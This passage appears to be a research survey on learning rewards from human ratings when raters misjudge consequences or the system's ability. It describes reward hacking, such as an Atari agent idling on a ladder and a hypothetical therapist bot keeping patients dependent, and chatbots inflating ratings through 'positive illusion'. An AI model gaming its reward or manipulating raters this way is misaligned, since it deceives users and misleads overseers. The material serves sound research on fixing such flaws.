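| Regret, rater thinks the row wraps round | 0 | 3 | A, 95% |
| Bootstrapped return, rater knows about the wall | 3 | 5 | B, 88% |
| Bootstrapped return, rater thinks the row wraps round | 8 | 5 | A, 95% |

Partial return predicts the same choice whatever the rater believes, which seems wrong. Regret and bootstrapped return predict identical choices here because both clips start in the same place, but they lead to different conclusions about what the rater wants. Regret-based learning assumes that the rater knows the best course of action. If the learner's model includes the wall and treats the rater as knowing about it, the preference for clip A can be explained only by the rater wanting the robot at the left-hand end.

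Some evidence suggests that people look ahead. In a grid-world experiment, Knox and colleagues found that regret predicted people's choices better than partial return did. But they had first taught the participants how the task worked, and they acknowledge that people will be worse at recognising the best actions where they have less expertise. *SP3O* (2026), a method for learning from clips, also assumes that raters extrapolate beyond the end of a clip, but it does not make all the assumptions of the regret model.

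### Expectations misread as rewards

If raters take into account what they expect to happen later, and the learner assumes that they don't, the learner will reward the system for being in promising situations. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) shows that this can lead to very bad results even when the rater's expectations are perfectly accurate.

They consider pairs of single-step clips that begin in the same state. The reward for the shared starting state cancels, so the rater's choice depends on how promising the next state looks. With unlimited comparisons that link all the states in this way, standard training learns a reward equal to the rater's estimate of future value, plus a constant.

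Suppose a goal is worth 100 to the rater, and the system has to pass through a doorway to reach it. Each step in the doorway is worth -1. After each visit to the goal, the system needs about 100 steps to get back, so repeated visits average about 1 per step. If the learned reward gives even 5 per step for standing in the doorway, the system maximizes that reward by standing there forever. This scores -1 per step by the rater's real values, the worst possible result.

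The example requires that the system can't return to the goal often and can stay indefinitely in some promising but unrewarding place. Both conditions held for an agent trained on a learned reward in the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge. The agent had to use a ladder on the way to a key, but it climbed to the top rung and stayed there, because the learned reward was high when the agent was about to succeed.

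Mistaking regret for reward does less damage. In *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023), the learner scores each action by how far it falls short of the best one available, then treats that score as a reward. The best action in any state scores zero and every other action scores below zero, so a system that maximises the total still picks the best action every time. This may help explain why standard training often works although its model of the rater is wrong. The result holds only if the scores are exact. If the learner slightly overestimates the best action in some state, a loop through that state can have a positive total, and the system may repeat it indefinitely.

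### Separating the goal from the expectation

To fix this, Marklund and Van Roy have the learner fit the rater's expectations as well as the rewards. They keep the usual choice formula but apply it to the difference in bootstrapped return.

The learner fits a reward for each action in each state and an expectation for each state where a clip might end. It then discards the expectations and trains the system on the rewards, so the system can pursue the rater's goal using better knowledge of the world than the rater has.

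Pairs of clips that end in the same place show why this can work. Suppose the robot steps left to the wall in one clip, and in another it does the same and then pushes left again without moving. The rater who thinks the row wraps round expects the same high reward after either clip, so these expectations cancel and only the penalty for the extra step affects the choice. The rater therefore prefers the shorter clip 73% of the time, and the learner correctly infers that pushing against the wall carries a penalty of 1. Once it knows the rewards, it can attribute the preference for clip A to the rater's expectations.

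Marklund and Van Roy prove a general version of this. They assume that a reward for each state and action captures what the rater wants over an endless future, and that the rater ranks clips by the future they imagine after each one. These imagined futures must all come from one fixed account of how the system will act and how the world will respond, and the clip must not affect how often each state occurs in the long run. Under these assumptions, if a combination of rewards and expectations explains all the rater's preferences, its rewards rank futures correctly. Adding fictitious states and actions extends the theorem to some cases where the clip does affect these long-run frequencies.

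The proof works because the imagined future affects a clip's score in only two ways. One effect depends on where the clip ends, and the fitted expectation absorbs it. The other comes from the average reward per step that the rater imagines, which shifts every reward by the same amount. This shift doesn't affect comparisons between endless futures, but it could matter in a task the system can finish early, because a bonus for every step would encourage the system to take longer.

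The theorem is consistent with Armstrong and Mindermann's result because it assumes a fixed account of how rewards and expectations produce choices. Inferring goals from ratings of clips has an advantage over inferring them from demonstrations. Clips show what happened, so a rater who misunderstands how the robot moves can still tell whether it reached the treasure.

In a simulation, two raters wanted a robot to reach the top right corner of a 25-cell grid, and one of them thought it could pass through the walls. The learner recovered the same reward from both, but needed about 15,000 comparisons from each to reduce the typical error to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. That is a lot of data for 25 cells, especially as the simulated raters followed the assumed formula exactly. Larger differences in the rater's expectations slowed learning considerably, and using only clips that ended in the same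 cell sped it up.

The table shows when each method would recover the rater's goals from unlimited comparisons, if the learner knows the true dynamics.

| How the rater really chooses | Learner assumes partial return | Learner assumes regret | Learner assumes bootstrapped return |
|---|---|---|---|
| By partial return | Yes | Not always | Yes |
| By regret, with correct beliefs | Yes | Yes | Yes |
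| By regret, with false beliefs | No | No | No |
| By bootstrapped return | Not always | Not always | Yes |

Bootstrapped return is the safest assumption, but it fails if raters with false beliefs judge the decision and ignore its outcome. Such a rater would approve of the robot pushing left at the wall, even after watching it make no progress. Knox and colleagues suspect that people can judge either decisions or outcomes, and that training or the design of the rating page can influence which they judge.

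The model also allows for only one set of expectations. But a rater who has just watched a robot hit a wall would presumably stop believing it could pass through, and their later choices would then conflict with their earlier ones. Marklund and Van Roy suggest modelling a rater who is uncertain and learns from the clips. They also suggest combining their approach with the theory of partial observation, because they assume that the rater sees every state in the clip.

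### Telling people that the ground is slippery

All of this matters only if people's feedback depends on what they think will happen. Yu Zhang, who had worked on GeReL, tested this with two colleagues in a randomised trial (Shaheen, West and Zhang, 2026, *Empirical Evidence and Analysis of a Critical Pitfall in Reward Learning*). They gave 211 people planning games in which an elf called Elfie has to cross a grid of 72 tiles to reach a cookie without falling into a hole.

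Participants first saw the ground as either dry grass or ice. They then read, by random assignment, either that the tiles were stable and the edges of the holes completely safe, or that the tiles were extremely slippery and sloped towards the drop. The goal stayed the same. Participants never saw Elfie carry out a plan, so they couldn't find out whether the instruction they had read was true.

Participants rated how likely Elfie was to slip on a path next to the holes, and then gave three kinds of feedback in random order. They chose between two paths, corrected a proposed path by dragging points on it, and stopped Elfie's plan by placing obstacles that made her find a new route. This last kind was a version of using an off switch. For each kind, Shaheen and colleagues measured whether the resulting paths were closer to the best route on stable ground or on slippery ground, where Elfie had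 a one-in-three chance of slipping on a tile beside a hole.

People who read the warning gave more cautious feedback. The table gives the differences between the two instructions in standard deviations, with 95% confidence intervals for the effect mediated by perceived risk.

| Difference between the two instructions | Grass | Ice |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived risk of slipping | 1.33 | 0.92 |
| Caution in feedback, through perceived risk | 0.59 (0.29 to 0.92) | 0.33 (0.15 to 0.55) |
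| Caution in feedback, remaining effect | 0.48 | 0.66 |

The effect through perceived risk averaged 0.46 standard deviations across the two settings, with an interval from 0.28 to 0.65. It did not differ detectably between grass and ice, or among the three kinds of feedback, so switching from preferences to corrections or an off switch is unlikely to remove the influence of false beliefs.

The evidence for the instructions' total effect is good because participants were randomly assigned to read them. The division of that effect into two parts is less certain. Shaheen and colleagues adjusted for each person's earlier answers and behaviour, but they could not randomly assign perceived risk, and people who saw more danger may have differed in other ways. The remaining effect might come from beliefs that a single five-point question didn't capture, or from participants doing what they thought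 the researchers wanted. The instructions described the ground without recommending a route, which should have made the latter less likely.

The participants were mostly students at one university, with an average age of 20. The instructions contradicted each other far more directly than real misconceptions usually would. The study also did not train a system on the feedback or test whether a belief model could correct the result.

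Shaheen and colleagues doubt that raters will always lose their false beliefs by watching the system at work, because a cautious person may keep stopping it before it takes the step that would prove them wrong.

### What the rater expects of the system itself

A rater may know exactly how slippery a road is and still be wrong about how well the car can drive on it. Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025), in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, study this kind of belief. Their rater imagines how the system will behave after training, and judges each action by where it would lead a system that behaves like that:

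advantage of an action = return if the system takes it and then acts as the rater expects − return if the system acts as the rater expects throughout

P(clip 1 preferred to clip 2) = sigmoid(beta × (total advantage of clip 1 − total advantage of clip 2))

The totals discount later steps by a factor γ. If the rater expects perfect behaviour from the system, the formula becomes the regret model.

In their main example, a car can take a short road along the edge of a cliff or a longer road well away from it. Suppose the short road is worth 1 more than the long road if the car stays on it, and 99 less if the car goes over the edge. A rater who trusts the car completely prefers the short road 73% of the time. If the trained car would actually go over the edge 3% of the time, the short road is worth 2 less than the long road on average, and a rater who knew this would prefer it only 12% of the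 time. A rater can also make the opposite mistake, underestimating a car that drives very well and so teaching it to take the long road.

A clip may show a car driving perfectly along a cliff, but the trained car may not reproduce that drive exactly, or may make a mistake further on. A rater who wants the best trained car should therefore sometimes prefer the worse of two clips.

Dandekar and colleagues call a rater's belief ideal if it leads to the ratings that would produce the best trained system from a fixed set of clips. If the system can learn any behaviour and receives unlimited, error-free ratings, raters should assume that it will act perfectly. With limited data or a limited system, they may do better to expect mistakes. The ideal is a theoretical reference point, and Dandekar and colleagues do not propose calculating it.

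They then bound the cost of a wrong belief. If the rater's estimate of one action's value differs from the ideal by δ, then:

return after training ≥ best achievable return − δ / (1 − γ)

The loss is at most ten times the rater's error when γ is 0.9, and at most a hundred times when γ is 0.99. If the rater is wrong about several actions, δ is the largest of those errors. A more precise version of the bound weights each error by how often the system visits the relevant state, so a mistake about a rare situation adds little to the loss.

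The first bound applies only under narrow conditions, where each clip lasts a single step, the rater never makes a random slip, and the system stores a separate choice for every state and follows every rating. A second bound allows for random slips, but Dandekar and colleagues offer it mainly for intuition. Neither bound covers neural networks, where changing the behaviour in one state can affect the behaviour in others.

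The proof also assumes that the ideal belief accurately estimates what the trained system will achieve, which the definition does not guarantee. Suppose training would produce a car that never falls. A rater who puts the chance of a fall at 0.99% slightly favours the cliff road, so this belief counts as ideal. Raising that estimate to 1.01% changes the value by only 0.02, and with γ at 0.9 the bound allows a loss of 0.2. But a rater with the higher estimate favours the long road, and the resulting loss is about 1 for a car that never falls. The bound holds if we measure δ from what the trained car would actually achieve.

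### When the matched belief is not the best

Dandekar and colleagues also trained simulated agents in a grid of 49 cells, with a goal worth 200 and two cliff cells worth −200. At every step, each agent had a fixed chance of moving at random, which represented any limit on its ability. The simulated rater assumed some level of this noise and preferred clips that would suit an agent with that level. The table gives the average return after training.

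| Noise the rater assumed | Real noise 0 | Real noise 0.1 | Real noise 0.3 | Real noise 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.92 | 3.11 | −4.07 | −8.45 |
| 0.1 | 3.49 | 1.47 | −4.92 | −10.91 |
| 0.3 | 1.71 | −0.88 | −3.70 | −8.18 |
| 0.5 | 3.47 | −0.32 | −4.14 | −7.36 |

Raters who knew the agent's real noise level produced the best result at three of the four levels. But at 0.1, they produced a return of 1.47, while raters who assumed a perfect agent produced 3.11. The 95% margins on these figures are about 0.15, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. At 0.3, the correct belief gave only a slightly better result, and the margins overlapped.

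A more accurate assumption about the agent's noise did not reliably help either. For an agent with noise of 0.5, assuming 0.1 was worse than assuming perfection. The experiment supports the claim that assuming a system is perfect can be harmful when it is very unreliable, but it doesn't show that making raters' beliefs more accurate will always improve training.

### A car that crashed, and one that did not

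Dandekar and colleagues tested whether real raters take the system's ability into account by showing people pairs of clips from a driving simulator. In each pair, one car saved time and the other drove more cautiously. For example, one overtook a slow car while the other stayed behind it. All the driving in the clips was legal and nobody crashed. Before seeing the clips, one group watched a video of the car driving well, another saw it drift across lanes and hit obstacles, and a third saw no video.

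The researchers collected data from 259 people. After attention checks, 146 remained, and they randomly removed a few more to leave 46 in each group. They averaged each person's ratings, using only the answers the person gave with extreme confidence.

People who had seen the crashes favoured cautious driving more than people who had seen the good driving did (p = 0.015). The difference was small (Cliff's delta = 0.31). This means that if we picked one person at random from each group, the one who had seen the crashes would have the more cautious average about 65% of the time, ignoring ties. Neither group differed significantly from the people who saw no video, so we can't tell from this study which video had the effect, or what raters assume about a car when they haven't been shown anything.

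The filtering is a weakness because it removed more than two fifths of the participants and then all the less confident answers of those who remained. Both steps came after the videos, so if the crash video also changed how confident people felt, or who passed the checks, the remaining answers may not be comparable. Dandekar and colleagues defend the filter by arguing that low confidence in online studies often reflects rushing or inattention.

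A belief about this particular car is also hard to distinguish from a general fear of accidents. Participants who had seen the crashes described the car's abilities less favourably, according to GPT-4's scores for their written comments. But the study, unlike Shaheen and colleagues' work on slippery ground, did not test whether those beliefs accounted for the change in ratings.

The clips point to a difficulty for Marklund and Van Roy's method. Nobody crashed in them, so a rater's dislike of crashes could affect their choices only through what they expected to happen later. A learner that discarded those expectations would learn little except that the rater likes faster progress. It would need clips that include crashes to learn how bad a crash is.

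Dandekar and colleagues recommend telling raters about the system's known limits and showing them representative samples of its current behaviour between rounds of training. They warn that hiding the system's failures would be manipulation. Its current behaviour may still be a poor guide to how it will behave after training. For example, if raters see that a car can't yet handle cliff roads and always steer it away from them, it may never learn to drive on them.

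### From roads and grids to text

Whether raters of text look ahead depends on what they are rating. If two answers respond to the same prompt and nothing of value happens afterwards, raters have no later consequences to misjudge, and the regret and partial-return formulas agree. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) notes that the usual method for training language models can be derived from either formula.

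Much of what people ask language models for has consequences. Code has to run, and someone may act on medical advice. The rater has to estimate the result unless the developer can show it to them before they judge, as in hindsight feedback.

In a conversation, each reply affects what the user says next, but developers often train on each reply as if the conversation ended there. Knox and colleagues argue that this makes sense if raters judge by regret, since the rating then already includes the reply's effect on the rest of the conversation. But the rating reflects the effect the rater expects, which may be wrong.

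If raters judge by bootstrapped return, training may reward a system for staying at a promising stage. Marklund and colleagues imagine an AI therapist for people with obsessive compulsive disorder. A good therapist might first ask a patient to resist washing their hands for a minute, then for gradually longer periods. A system that learned to value the first step for its own sake could keep repeating the one-minute exercise and never cure the patient, because a cured patient would stop coming.

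Separating a rater's goals from their expectations also looks harder with text. In the robot example, the expectations cancelled because two clips could end in the same cell. Two different answers to a prompt always end in different texts, so an ordinary comparison doesn't show how much of a preference comes from the answer and how much from what the rater expects to follow. The developer would have to describe the outcome in some other way. For example, the outcome could be the state of a program after an agent has edited it, since different edits can produce the same program.

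The two studies with people show that changing what people expect changes their ratings. That probably holds for text too, at least when raters are told something that clearly bears on their choice. But the participants could not check what the researchers told them about the ground, and they had little information about the car. A person reading an answer already knows something about the subject and can look for errors. Neither study measured how often raters of text hold false beliefs, or whether they can spot a false claim or a faulty proof.

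The closest parallel is probably an agent that works on a computer. Suppose one clip shows it changing a company's database directly, and another shows it making a backup first. Both succeed, and the first is quicker. A rater who thinks the agent never makes mistakes has little reason to prefer the backup, just as a rater who trusts the car has little reason to prefer that it avoid the cliff. Researchers could test this by telling two groups of raters different error rates for the same agent and asking both groups to compare the same clips.

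## Estimating how far each judgement can be trusted

Some simpler proposals estimate only how reliable each judgement is, without modelling what the rater believed, and give less weight to doubtful judgements. The learner then needs one number for each rater or each comparison, usually the rationality parameter, beta.

Developers could add estimates of each judgement's reliability to existing training methods with little effort. But this approach treats ignorance as a kind of noise, and a rater who is confidently wrong may make the same errors consistently.

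### Raters with specialisms

Daniels-Koch and Freedman (2022), in *The Expertise Problem*, considered raters who know more about some things than others. An earlier project on summaries, for example, had trained some raters to judge summaries of Reddit posts and others to judge summaries of CNN stories. Daniels-Koch and Freedman let beta depend on the rater and on the pair being compared:

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(beta(rater, A, B) × (value of A − value of B))

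They simulated four raters, each with a high beta for pairs of clips near the centre of a specialism and a lower one further away. The learner had to train a system to balance a pole on a cart, and another to make a simulated figure walk. When it chose raters at random, the systems scored 396 and 259 on average. When it always asked the rater with the highest beta for the pair in question, they scored 756 and 890. (These are averages of five runs, and the pole scores varied a great deal from run to run.)

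Some pairs fell outside every rater's specialism, often because the two clips were very different. Choosing pairs of similar clips raised the walking score to 950 but lowered the pole score to 580, possibly because the learner gets little information from comparing similar clips.

The experiment shows what a learner could gain by knowing who is good at what, but not how to find that out, since Daniels-Koch and Freedman gave the learner the betas. They report that their first attempts to estimate expertise suggested it would be difficult. Their raters' ignorance was also convenient, because outside their specialisms they came closer to guessing at random but never leaned towards the worse clip.

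### Less weight for hard questions

Singhal, Laidlaw and Dragan (2024), in *Scalable Oversight by Accounting for Unreliable Feedback*, applied the idea to language models. They blame unreliable feedback for reward models that care too much about length or agreement with the user and too little about factual correctness. Their remedy adjusts the Bradley-Terry formula for how well a rater's choice is likely to match the rater's true preference. Horter and colleagues describe this as setting beta by the estimated difficulty of the comparison, using either a model's prediction or signals such as clicks and time spent. In outline:

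P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(beta(difficulty) × (value of A − value of B))

In a setting where raters were likely to be unreliable, the resulting reward models gave factuality more weight than those from existing methods did. This makes sense if raters can tell true answers from false ones on easy questions but judge by length on hard ones. If the hard comparisons count for less, the reward model learns how much factuality matters mainly from the easy ones.

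Raters' behaviour does not always show how difficult a judgement is, though. In the experiment by Wen and colleagues, a learner that treated extra time as a sign of care would have put more trust in the raters whom the trained model's programs misled. *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues, 2026) reports that, in a 2025 follow-up, Singhal and colleagues estimated how reliable each judgement was and weighted the reward model's training accordingly.

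### Why a positive beta cannot reverse a preference

Suppose a share p of raters prefers answer A to answer B. The learner looks for the gap in value that would produce this share. Solving p = sigmoid(beta × gap) for the gap gives:

gap = ln(p / (1 − p)) / beta

The logarithm is positive whenever p is above one half, and dividing it by a positive beta keeps it positive, so the answer that most raters prefer always gets the higher value. If 80% prefer A, the gap is 1.39 at beta 1 and 2.77 at beta 0.5. Trusting the raters less, which means using a lower beta, makes the inferred gap bigger, because less reliable raters would agree 80% of the time only if the difference were larger.

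How can a low beta help, then? A reward model does not fit each comparison separately. All the comparisons share the same parameters, and each one pulls on them. When a rater chooses A, the pull towards a larger gap is:

pull = beta × (1 − sigmoid(beta × gap))

At the start of training, when the gap is zero, this equals beta / 2. A comparison with a beta of 0.1 therefore has a tenth as much influence as one with a beta of 1, and more reliable comparisons can outweigh it.

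In the first section's example, raters who could not check the confident false answer preferred it 80% of the time, while informed raters preferred it 10% of the time. Suppose informed raters, whose beta stays at 1, make a quarter of the comparisons, and the reward model has to fit a single reward gap to all the comparisons. The table gives the inferred advantage of the false answer, whose true advantage is −2.2.

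| Beta for raters who cannot check | A quarter of comparisons from informed raters | No informed raters |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.51 | 1.39 |
| 0.5 | 0.11 | 2.77 |
| 0.1 | −1.38 | 13.86 |
| 0 | −2.20 | Undetermined |

If the data include some informed raters, a low enough beta puts the hedged answer ahead, though halving beta is not enough here. Without informed raters, lowering beta never helps, and it makes the error much worse if training runs to the end. A developer can avoid the inflated numbers by leaving beta at 1 and multiplying the comparison's training loss by a small weight, but the gap still has the wrong sign. A weight of zero removes the comparison from training, which leaves the learner with no information about the two answers.

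Reliability weighting can therefore reduce the effect of a systematic error, provided that better judgements elsewhere in the data bear on the same question. Lang and Forré's feature-based proposal also generalises from easy cases to hard ones, but it uses the mistaken choices as evidence, while a low beta mostly discards them.

Allowing beta to be negative would not solve the problem by itself. Beta would have to be about −0.6 to turn the 80% preference into the true gap of −2.2. If the confident answer had been true, its real advantage would have been 1.8, and the right beta would have been about 0.8. The rater is in the same state of mind in both cases, so the developer would have to know whether the answer was true to choose between the two betas.

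### A language model that looks for biased choices

Horter and colleagues avoid this limit by adding a second opinion. They target cognitive bias, such as the mistake most people make in a well-known puzzle about Linda, a former student activist. Most people say Linda is more likely to be a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement than to be a bank teller. This can't be right, because every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller.

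In their method, a language model acts as a judge and estimates the probability that the rater's choice reflects a bias. Beta then follows from this bias score:

beta = sigmoid(k × (threshold − bias score))

On the larger of the two datasets, k was 30 and the threshold was 0.4. With these settings, beta falls sharply around the threshold, from 0.95 at a bias score of 0.3 to 0.05 at a score of 0.5.

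The score depends on which answer the rater chose. On the same question, a rater who says that Linda is a bank teller gets a high beta, and one who gives the biased answer gets a low one. This lets the method overturn a majority. Suppose three labels in four favour the biased answer. With any fixed positive beta, the biased answer wins. If the biased choices get a beta of 0.05 and the others 0.95, the unbiased answer comes out ahead by about 2.6. In general, the unbiased answer wins when the ratio of its beta to the biased answer's beta is greater than the ratio of biased to unbiased labels, which is three to one here.

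The derivation above still holds, because it assumed one beta for both possible choices. If beta depends on the choice, the formula no longer describes a rater, because the probabilities of the two choices need not add up to 1. In this example, they would add up to about 1.4. The extra information comes from the judge, whose output in effect determines which answer is preferred.

Horter and colleagues ran their experiments without human raters. They took questions designed to provoke biases, paired a correct answer to each with a biased one, and marked the biased answer as preferred three times out of four. The BRU dataset has 205 questions covering eight biases, with only 21 questions in the test set. The CogBias dataset has about 29,000 cases covering 29 biases, with 2,900 in the test set. They trained reward models on these labels and then used reinforcement learning to train Mistral-7B,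 a small open model.

The next table gives the share of correct answers on CogBias for different mixtures of labels. Before this training, the model scored 42.4%.

| Correct to biased labels | Beta fixed at 1 | Beta set by the judge |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1 | 47.9% | 82.7% |
| 1 to 3 | 1.8% | 67.6% |
| 1 to 5 | 1.8% | 53.5% |

Neither random betas nor fixed betas of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 did better than a beta of 1, as expected from the derivation. On BRU, the method scored 49.2%, while the baselines scored 9% to 10%. The method also beat the untrained model by 8.3 points, but with 21 test questions this difference was not statistically significant. A second model, Qwen3-8B, improved from 45.8% to 60.0% on CogBias. Training on CogBias left Mistral's score on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, almost unchanged.

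An extra experiment on BRU comes close to testing the derivation directly. Horter and colleagues removed the rater's choice of answer from beta, so that it reflected only how likely the question was to provoke a bias. The score fell to 9.4%, against 9.9% for a fixed beta. When beta used the rater's choice but not the question's likelihood of provoking a bias, the score was 54.6%. They had expected weighting by question alone to do badly, because it also discards careful answers to tricky questions. This dataset added another obstacle, because most labels were wrong on every question and the learner had no better ones to rely on.

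The results depend heavily on the judge's accuracy. For BRU, the judge was ChatGPT 5.2 Thinking, which identified the more biased answer 98% of the time. For CogBias, it was a small Mistral model, which was right 82% of the time after Horter and colleagues corrected its scores. They used 20 labelled examples of each bias to find the types of bias on which the judge consistently chose the wrong answer, and reversed its scores for those. The trained model improved by over 80 percentage points where the judge was more than 85% accurate, but by at most one point where it was less than 55% accurate.

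Horter and colleagues also added noise to the judge's scores and found that the changes to beta still did more good than harm on average when the judge was right only 57% of the time. But they measured this on the betas and did not retrain the model, and a beta can move in the right direction without moving far enough to overturn a three-to-one majority.

If the judge can recognise the better answer, the developer may not need the rater. The baselines all used fixed or random betas, and a more demanding comparison would have trained the model on the judge's own choices. On these datasets that might have worked about as well, because the simulated raters knew nothing that the judge did not. Real raters do know things the judge doesn't, including what they want, and the method might preserve more of that knowledge, but these experiments can't show whether it does.

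The judge can catch an error most easily when it has a recognisable form, as in the Linda puzzle. A rater who believes a false claim about chemistry has committed no fallacy, so the judge would have to know the chemistry to catch the mistake. Horter and colleagues acknowledge the risk of paternalism in letting a language model discount what people say they prefer. They respond that they do so only where psychologists have long found that people choose less rationally.

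### What disagreement can reveal

If some raters know about a problem and others don't, their choices should conflict. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, looked for such conflicts without trying to explain them. They define hidden context as anything that affects raters' choices but is not part of the reward model's input, such as a rater's income, instructions or lapses of reasoning. A rater's knowledge and beliefs also fit this definition.

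They proved that standard training deals with hidden context by a voting rule, the Borda count. If the comparisons pair up answers at random, the learned reward ranks each answer by:

Borda count = average probability that raters prefer it to another answer

This rule counts how often people prefer an answer but not how much it matters to them. In the paper's example, a chatbot advises students on college admissions. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an aid programme for poorer students. Suppose the information is worth 20 units to the one student in five who needs it and −1 to each of the others. Its average value is 0.2 × 20 − 0.8 × 1 = 3.2, but standard training teaches the chatbot to leave it out because 80% prefer the answer without it.

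The same happens when the minority is better informed. If one of five raters notices that a medical answer recommends two drugs that are dangerous together, the other four outvote them.

Distributional preference learning replaces the single score for each answer with a range of possible scores and their probabilities. An answer that everyone likes gets a narrow range around a high value, and an answer that divides raters gets a wide one. The developer can then look into the divisive answers, or train the model cautiously by scoring each answer near the bottom of its range.

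Siththaranjan and colleagues tested this on a public Anthropic dataset in which some raters had chosen the more helpful response and others the less harmful one. The reward model was not given the instructions behind each comparison, but the method still detected the conflict. Cautious scoring also greatly reduced how often the reward model preferred a response that complied with a jailbreak, a prompt designed to make a chatbot do what it should refuse. Many jailbreaks work by setting helpfulness against harmlessness, so the two groups of raters disagree about these responses.

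A wide range of scores is a useful sign that some raters may lack the knowledge to judge an answer. But the range is just as wide when the minority is mistaken as when it is right, so someone still has to find out which group to believe. And if no rater notices the dangerous combination of drugs, there is no disagreement to detect.

Some methods use rater disagreement directly to set how much each comparison counts in training. In *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, Huang, Zong and colleagues object to training on disputed pairs as if raters had been unanimous, and scale the updates by agreement. This is sensible when raters disagree because of taste or carelessness, but when nearly all of them share a misconception, agreement is high and the false answer gets close to full weight.

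### Raters who are wrong more often than right

Statisticians have long had models in which a rater's choice can count as evidence for the opposite. Dawid and Skene published a method in 1979 for estimating the error rates of several observers, and later researchers combined it with the Bradley-Terry formula. Hosseini and colleagues give the combined version, in which q is the probability that a rater reports the preference the values imply, and otherwise reports the reverse:

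P(A preferred to B) = q × sigmoid(gap) + (1 − q) × sigmoid(−gap)

An 80% preference for A implies that A is better by 1.95 if q is 0.9, and worse by 1.95 if q is 0.1. If q is 0.5, the rater's choices carry no information. A simpler version keeps the ordinary formula and lets beta be negative.

These models can represent reversed raters, which a positive beta can't, but the data alone do not determine which raters are reversed. Changing the sign of every value and of every rater's beta leaves all the predicted choices the same. This is the same problem as the contrary person in Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem, except that it affects the whole group of raters at once.

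Hosseini and colleagues break the tie by assuming that reliable raters outnumber reversed ones. Their learner starts with equal trust in every rater and no estimate of values, so the majority sets the direction. Its trust in each rater then rises or falls according to how well that rater agrees with it. In simulations, the learner found the right direction in all 200 runs with three reliable raters and one reversed one, and the wrong direction in all 200 runs with one reliable rater and three reversed ones. When it started with strong random estimates of values, it found the right direction only 36% of the time, even with a reliable majority.

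When that assumption holds, the method works well. On a simulated robot task with one reversed rater in four, it succeeded about 85% of the time, while standard training almost never did. A consistently reversed rater can be more useful than one who guesses. On the walking task, a group of two reliable raters, two guessers and one reversed rater gave a score of 533 after 500 comparisons. With a third guesser in place of the reversed rater, the score was 263.

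Real ignorance rarely looks like this, because a person with a misconception is wrong about the questions it affects and right about most others. When Hosseini and colleagues simulated a rater who reversed only a quarter or half of the choices, the learner's trust in that rater settled near zero or slightly above it, so the learner mostly ignored the rater's choices instead of correcting the reversed ones. Correcting them would take a separate estimate for each kind of question. *When Human Preferences Flip*, by Xu, Ye and colleagues, lets the chance of a reversal vary from one comparison to the next. But then the majority also has to be right about each kind of question, which it isn't when most raters share a misconception.

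The method can even strengthen the majority's error. *RE-PO* (2025) adapts the Dawid-Skene approach to language models by alternately estimating the probability that each label is correct and training the model with those probabilities as weights. Suppose every rater has a q of 0.8, and the model currently gives the false answer an 80% chance of being preferred. By Bayes' rule, RE-PO then gives a label that favours the false answer a 94% probability of being correct, and a label that favours the true answer only 50%. The better-informed raters lose influence because they disagree with a model that has already learned the other raters' error.

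Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the Signal in the Spam*, prove that a related algorithm converges, and report that it copes well with both careless and malicious workers. Such methods were built to handle these workers, and in that setting it is often reasonable to assume that most raters are reliable. That assumption may be less reasonable when language models do the rating, since models with similar training could easily share mistakes. Qian, Sun and colleagues (2026) estimate the reliability of each model in a panel of language models without human labels for calibration. Xu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth*, also estimate each model's reliability, and warn that under the wrong assumptions more data can make an evaluation "more confidently wrong".

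Instead of trusting the majority, a developer can calibrate the estimates on questions with known answers. A small number can be enough, since a rater who is right only 20% of the time about some kind of question has about a 97% chance of getting fewer than five out of ten correct. Horter and colleagues used 20 examples of each bias for the same purpose with their judge. However, the known questions must resemble the ones that mislead the rater, and someone must have answered them correctly. A developer can arrange that for logic puzzles and common misconceptions. For long proofs or large programs, the developer has to pay experts to check a sample, and where no expert can check the work, the estimates can't be calibrated this way.

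Hosseini and colleagues warn that their model assumes all raters want the same thing. If a minority disagrees because it has different needs, like the students who want to hear about the Pell Grant, the learner may treat the minority's choices as errors and train the system to do the opposite of what those raters asked for.

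## Giving raters the missing knowledge instead of modelling its absence

The proposals so far try to allow for the rater's ignorance. A developer can instead give the rater the missing knowledge before they judge. If that works, the rater's choices come closer to what the standard formula assumes, and the learner may not need a model of the rater's beliefs.

### Judging advice by where it led

*RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) considers advice whose value depends on what the user does with it. A shopper who rates a chatbot as soon as the conversation ends has to predict whether the purchase will turn out well, based largely on what the chatbot has just said. The chatbot can therefore raise its rating by making the shopper more optimistic, even if its advice is bad. Liang and colleagues call the result "positive illusion", in which the chatbot invents or exaggerates good points and plays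 down bad ones.

Their remedy, reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation (RLHS), shows the rater a simulated outcome first:

1. The user talks to the chatbot and decides what to do, such as which product to buy.
2. A simulator, which is another language model, generates the result, such as whether the product has the feature the user needed.
3. The rater, who may be the user, judges the chatbot knowing both the conversation and the result.
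4. The developer trains the chatbot on these judgements by the usual methods.

The two ways of rating measure different things:

foresight value = expected value of what follows, according to the user's beliefs after the conversation

hindsight value = expected value of what follows, according to the simulator's beliefs

In both cases the conversation affects what the user does. But the developer can keep the conversation out of the simulator's prompt, so that nothing the chatbot says changes the simulator's beliefs about the product.

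Suppose the confident answer from the first section, worth 2 if true and −2 if false, has an even chance of being true. A rater who knows this prefers it to the hedged answer, worth 0.2, about 45% of the time. If more assured wording raises the rater's confidence in the answer to 90%, the rater prefers it 80% of the time, so training rewards the wording. Now suppose the rater first sees an outcome from a simulator that also gives the answer an even chance of being true. The rater prefers the answer 86% of the time when the simulated outcome shows it to be true and 10% when it shows it to be false, which averages 48% whatever the wording.

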